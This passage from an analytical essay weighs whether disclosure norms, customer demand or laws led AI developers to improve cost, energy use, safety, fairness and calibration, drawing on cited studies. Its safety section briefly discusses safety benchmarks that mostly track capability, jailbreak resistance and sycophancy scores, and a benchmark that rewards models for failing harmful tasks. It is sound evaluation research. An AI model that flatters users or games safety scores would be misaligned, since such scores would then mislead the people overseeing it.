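Some of the savings came from better chips and from companies cutting their profit margins. Gundlach and colleagues tried to remove both effects by looking only at models that any company can host, where competition keeps margins thin, and dividing by the fall in hardware prices. The remaining savings were about a factor of three a year, which they attribute to better algorithms, including distillation and sparse models. This estimate includes any other effects they failed to measure, but it would be hard to explain without a lot of research on efficiency.

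Operating cost is the obvious reason for that research. If a company serves a billion answers a day at 0.2 cents each, halving the cost saves a million dollars a day, whether or not the company reports its efficiency. Meanwhile, *On the Opportunities of Green Computing* (2023) sampled 20 popular benchmarks and found that ten still had no efficiency results. The leaderboard theory predicted this pattern for properties that users pay for.

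Although cheaper models became available, the cost of running the best models rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year because they were larger and reasoned for longer. If that cost had stayed constant, scores on GPQA-Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, would have improved only about half as fast. Labs seem to have spent much of their savings on improving accuracy, like the team that halved E and tripled H.

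### Energy use fell while disclosure did too

A model that uses less computation per answer usually uses less electricity. Gundlach and colleagues cite experiments by Saad-Falcon and colleagues in which energy efficiency improved by a factor of 3.1 between 2023 and 2025, after adjusting for better hardware. If reporting had driven this improvement, we would expect developers to have been disclosing more about energy use during that period.

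In *Misinformation by Omission*, Luccioni, Gamazaychikov and colleagues (2025) examined 754 notable models released between 2010 and early 2025. No developer reported energy use or emissions before 2019. The share who did peaked at 10% in 2022 and then fell sharply, and by early 2025 most notable models came without even the information outsiders need for an estimate. Luccioni and colleagues also examined model use on OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many models. In May 2025, models with published energy or emissions figures handled only 2% of the tokens, so most customers could not have chosen a model by its emissions.

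Developers may still have measured energy privately, since they pay for it. But public disclosure can't explain gains that continued as disclosure declined.

*Beyond State-of-the-Art* (McGinness, Pagendam and Offner, 2026) used a language model to check the 5,285 papers accepted to the main track of NeurIPS 2025. About 40% reported how much computing their methods used, and about 1% mentioned any environmental impact. NeurIPS and ICML ask authors to declare their computing resources, as *Evaluating the Energy Consumption of Machine Learning* (2024) notes, but NeurIPS has no similar requirement for carbon. We would expect this gap if authors mostly disclose what a form asks for, but reviewers' interest in computing use could also produce it.

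The 1% could include many false positives, because McGinness and colleagues chose their model by how often it agreed with other language models. Even so, very few of these authors discussed emissions.

Some researchers pursue energy savings as a goal. *A Systematic Review of Green AI* (2023) found 98 peer-reviewed papers on the subject and rapid growth since 2020. Most reported significant savings, "up to 115%", with little or no loss of accuracy. Savings can't exceed 100% of the energy a model uses, so the top figure must have a different baseline. Like fairness, Green AI has grown as a specialty without changing what most other authors report.

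Emissions reporting also appears rare on model hubs. Hugging Face added a field for carbon emissions in 2022, and *Hugging Carbon* puts its coverage at under 0.2% of repositories. Chakraborti and colleagues found 0.7% in 2024, but only among models that looked ready to use, so the two figures don't prove a decline. To estimate total emissions from 5,227 popular models, Wang, Ming and colleagues had to infer missing hardware, locations and training times from patterns in other models. They arrived at 60,000 metric tons of carbon dioxide equivalent, plus or minus 24,000.

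Wan and colleagues found that only Meta, among the biggest American technology companies, disclosed anything about the environmental impact of building its models. Meta reported two emissions totals for the same training, 1,999 tons based on the local electricity supply and zero after counting the clean energy it had bought to match its use. Both totals can be correct, but the second would stay at zero if Meta doubled the electricity it used for training and bought enough clean energy to match.

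Carbon emissions are a poor measure of whether researchers built a more efficient model, because they also depend on the electricity grid. A training run that uses 1,000 megawatt-hours produces 400 tons of emissions on a grid that emits 400 grams per kilowatt-hour, and 50 tons on one that emits 50 grams. Moving the job to the cleaner grid would cut emissions more than most algorithmic improvements, but it involves no machine learning research. Anyone who wants to reward efficient methods should also ask for the energy or computing used.

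Missing energy figures can also make developers more reluctant to publish any. Luccioni and colleagues read 100 news articles about ChatGPT's energy use, and 53 repeated an estimate of 3 watt-hours per request or said that a request used ten times as much energy as a Google search. The estimate combined a remark by the chairman of Google's parent company, who had no inside knowledge of ChatGPT, with a figure for searches that Google published in 2009. Luccioni and colleagues argue that such overestimates hurt developers' reputations and make them disclose even less. Overestimates could also prompt developers to publish their own figures. In August 2025, Google announced that a typical text request to its Gemini app used 0.24 watt-hours, less than a tenth of the popular estimate for ChatGPT.

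### Letting cost decide between models

Reporting a cost is easier than letting it influence a decision. McGinness and colleagues propose a rule for doing so, called the Smallest Model that Achieves the Job. A researcher finds the most accurate model, keeps every other model whose accuracy is within the combined uncertainty of the two, and picks the cheapest:

acceptable gap = √(u₁² + u₂²)

Here u₁ and u₂ are the uncertainties of the two scores. If the best model scores 90% give or take 2 points, and a more efficient one scores 88% give or take 1.5, the acceptable gap is 2.5 points. The actual gap is 2 points, so the more efficient model is preferred.

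McGinness and colleagues followed the same principle in their own study. They tried eight language models on 200 papers, found that the five strongest agreed at least 90% of the time, and used the smallest of the five for the remaining papers. They clearly used a second property to choose a model, but they were already committed to that principle.

Careless testing makes the rule more permissive. With uncertainties of 5 points each, the acceptable gap grows to about 7 points, and a clearly worse model can pass because nobody tested it enough. A conference that adopted the rule would have to set a minimum test size.

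### Harmful output and misuse

Safety is the clearest example of a property besides accuracy that became a goal for much of the field. The share of conference papers on safety grew more than tenfold between 2020 and 2025, by Silva's count. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks. Companies work on safety too. One employee told Reuel and colleagues that testing for sensitive content was "heavily prioritized" and very intensive, especially at OpenAI and Anthropic.

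Model cards and HELM both encouraged developers to report harms, so reporting norms could have contributed to work on safety. But a chatbot that gives instructions for a crime can embarrass its developer, drive away customers and attract regulators. Developers would probably have worked on safety for those reasons alone.

The benchmarks also show which kinds of safety are easiest to aim for. Yu and colleagues found that 170 of the 210 tested only for known risks with fixed questions, such as a standard list of harmful requests. For 166, the main result was a simple pass rate, and only 36 distinguished between more and less severe harms.

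A pass rate can lead developers to prioritize the wrong problem. Yu and colleagues suggest multiplying the share of harmful requests that a model answers by how common such requests are. Claude 3 Haiku refused 95.1% of hateful requests and 84.8% of sexual ones, but sexual requests were about 42 times as common. By this formula, the model would answer about 70 hateful requests and about 9,000 sexual ones per million conversations. (The paper gives 1,200 for sexual requests, which doesn't match its formula.) Each hateful answer may still do more harm, so developers would also need to consider severity.

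### Safety scores that follow capability

A rising safety score doesn't prove anyone worked on safety. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, argue that many safety benchmarks mostly measure how capable a model is, which lets companies present gains in capability as progress on safety. They combined the results of standard capability tests into a single score for each of 26 chat models, then measured the correlation between the models' ranking on that score and their ranking on each safety benchmark. A correlation of 1 means the rankings are identical, and −1 means they are reversed.

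| Benchmark | A high score means that the model | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognizes everyday moral norms | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| AdvGLUE | Copes with typos and rewording | 0.66 |
| CrowS-Pairs | Avoids stereotypes | 0.29 |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Resists attempts to defeat its safeguards | −0.31 |
| Sycophancy | Doesn't just repeat the user's opinion | −0.67 |
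| WMDP (biosecurity) | Lacks knowledge useful for weapons | −0.88 |

About half of the benchmarks correlated highly with capability. Simple robustness tests followed capability closely, as they had in HELM, but resistance to jailbreaks did not.

Whether calibration scores tracked accuracy depended on the metric. Across models, the Brier score had a correlation of 0.96 with accuracy on a language test, compared with 0.20 for a measure of calibration error similar to the ECE. The Brier score depends on accuracy as well as calibration. For example, suppose one model is right 90% of the time and always reports 90% confidence, while another is right 60% of the time and always reports 60%. Both are perfectly calibrated, but their Brier scores are 0.09 and 0.24, where lower is better. A lab could improve its model's Brier score just by making the model more accurate.

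The claim about half of all benchmarks depends on which ones count as safety benchmarks. Ren and colleagues included GPQA, which most people use as a science test, and Chatbot Arena, where users vote for the answer they prefer. Some safety researchers do use both, but a narrower list would have given a lower share. The WMDP result is close to inevitable, because a model that knows more biology will usually know more dangerous biology.

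A commenter on *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research* (adamk, Ren and colleagues, 2024), a summary of the paper, raised a more basic objection. Newer models tend to be more capable and to have had more safety training, so the two scores could rise together even if greater capability didn't improve safety. In reply, adamk agreed that the correlations don't establish causation and could change with new techniques, and described them as a starting point for predicting which problems will remain as models get larger.

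I think the objection is right, and it limits what we can infer about researchers' goals from the correlations. When the correlation is high, we can't credit a better score to safety research, though such research may still have taken place. A fairer test would compare versions of the same model before and after safety training. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of research on AI agents, reports that safety training reduced agents' vulnerability by much more than general improvements would predict. In those cases, at least, developers were working on safety itself.

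Correlations from a small set of models can also be very unstable. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) compared how models judged the safety of recorded actions with how often they carried out harmful tasks. The correlation between the two safety scores was −0.64 across seven models, which looked like a trade-off, but 0.02 across 18 models.

They also found that a safety benchmark's correlation with capability can depend heavily on the metric used. On R-Judge, where models label records as safe or unsafe, one measure of accuracy had a correlation of 0.71 with general knowledge, but the share of harmless records correctly cleared had a correlation of only 0.16. R-Judge's official score, F1, has a worse problem, because a program that labels everything "unsafe" gets 0.69, which is higher than five of the 21 models tested.

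Another benchmark, AgentHarm, scores a model by how little of a harmful task it completes, without checking whether it refused. The small Llama-3.1-8B came first, possibly because it wasn't skilled enough to finish the tasks. A developer could therefore raise some safety scores by making a model more capable and others by making it less capable.

Ren and colleagues doubt that norms can solve this. Early researchers on robustness to corrupted images proposed scores that adjusted for a model's general ability, but later papers drifted back to unadjusted scores. Google DeepMind has also reported one part of the bias benchmark BBQ as a safety result, although BBQ's creators included it only for comparison. If a popular score is easy to raise by making models more capable, a note about its proper use probably won't stop people from doing so.

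### What developers must document by law

The newest pressure comes from legislation. Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation of how they trained and tested each model, how much computing they used and the model's known or estimated energy consumption. Developers of the most powerful models must also assess and reduce serious risks and report major incidents. The act exempts most open-source models from the technical documentation requirement and gives developers of older models until August 2027 to comply. It set August 2026 as the date from which the European Commission could fine developers.

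A voluntary code of practice published in July 2025 gives companies a way to show that they comply and includes a standard documentation form. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, but Meta refused, despite its better record on carbon disclosure.

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers of the most powerful models to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, summarize their risk assessments when they release a new model, and report critical safety incidents to the state. It doesn't require them to publish anything about bias or energy.

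It is too early to see much effect. Reuel and colleagues' data on release reports end in September 2025, and Wan and colleagues published their index that December. The EU rule on energy may never show up in such audits, even if every company complies fully, because developers give the documentation to regulators on request and don't have to publish it.

SB 53 should be easier to study because its documents are public. If reports on catastrophic risks became more detailed in 2026 while reports on bias and energy did not, the law would be a likely cause. The growth in safety research was well under way by 2024, so neither law can have started it, though companies may have prepared for regulation they expected.

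### Comparing the cases

Fairness and calibration make useful additions to the comparison, because neither has spread far beyond its own specialty.

| Property | Reporting norm | Paying audience | Legal duty | Cheap to measure? | Became a target? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running cost | Partial | Strong | None to reduce it | Yes | Yes |
| Carbon emissions | Partial | Weak | Energy records (EU) | Roughly | In a specialty |
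| Harmful output and misuse | Partial | Strong | Yes, for the most powerful models | Yes, for known harms | Yes |
| Fairness between groups | Strong | Mixed | Some products, such as hiring tools in New York City | Often not | Mainly in a specialty |
| Calibration | Weak | Weak | None specific | Yes, if the model reveals its confidence | In a specialty |

Fairness had the strongest reporting norm, yet running cost, which had a much weaker one, became the more common target. A strong norm was evidently not enough by itself, and efficiency didn't need one. Ease of measurement wasn't enough either, or calibration, which is easy to measure, would have spread further.

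A paying audience could explain every row of the table, but the evidence for that explanation is weaker than it looks, because it is easy to conclude that customers care about safety after seeing companies spend money on it. A better test would ask people who don't know the outcomes to rate customer demand from old contracts and purchasing questionnaires. Five cases are also too few to separate four possible causes. Harmful output, for example, has a norm, a paying audience, a law and convenient tests, so the table can't show what would have happened if one of them had been missing.

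Comparisons within one property would be more informative. A company might use the same model card template for hiring tools it sells in New York City and for other software it sells there that the city's bias audit law doesn't cover. If its engineers reduced gaps between groups only in the hiring tools, the law or the company's customers would be a better explanation than the template.

Norms may also have helped indirectly, by giving lawmakers and customers documentation formats to use. Chakraborti and colleagues point out that Recital 89 of the AI Act encourages open-source developers to adopt model cards and data sheets. Lawmakers would probably have asked for documentation anyway, but the norms let them recommend formats that developers already knew.

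Prices are a second example. Gundlach and colleagues could calculate the cost of running a benchmark only because Epoch AI had recorded how many tokens each model used. A customer who compares prices per token could pick a model that looks cheap but uses ten times as many tokens. If evaluators routinely published the total cost beside the score, as Gundlach and colleagues recommend, developers would have more reason to reduce it.
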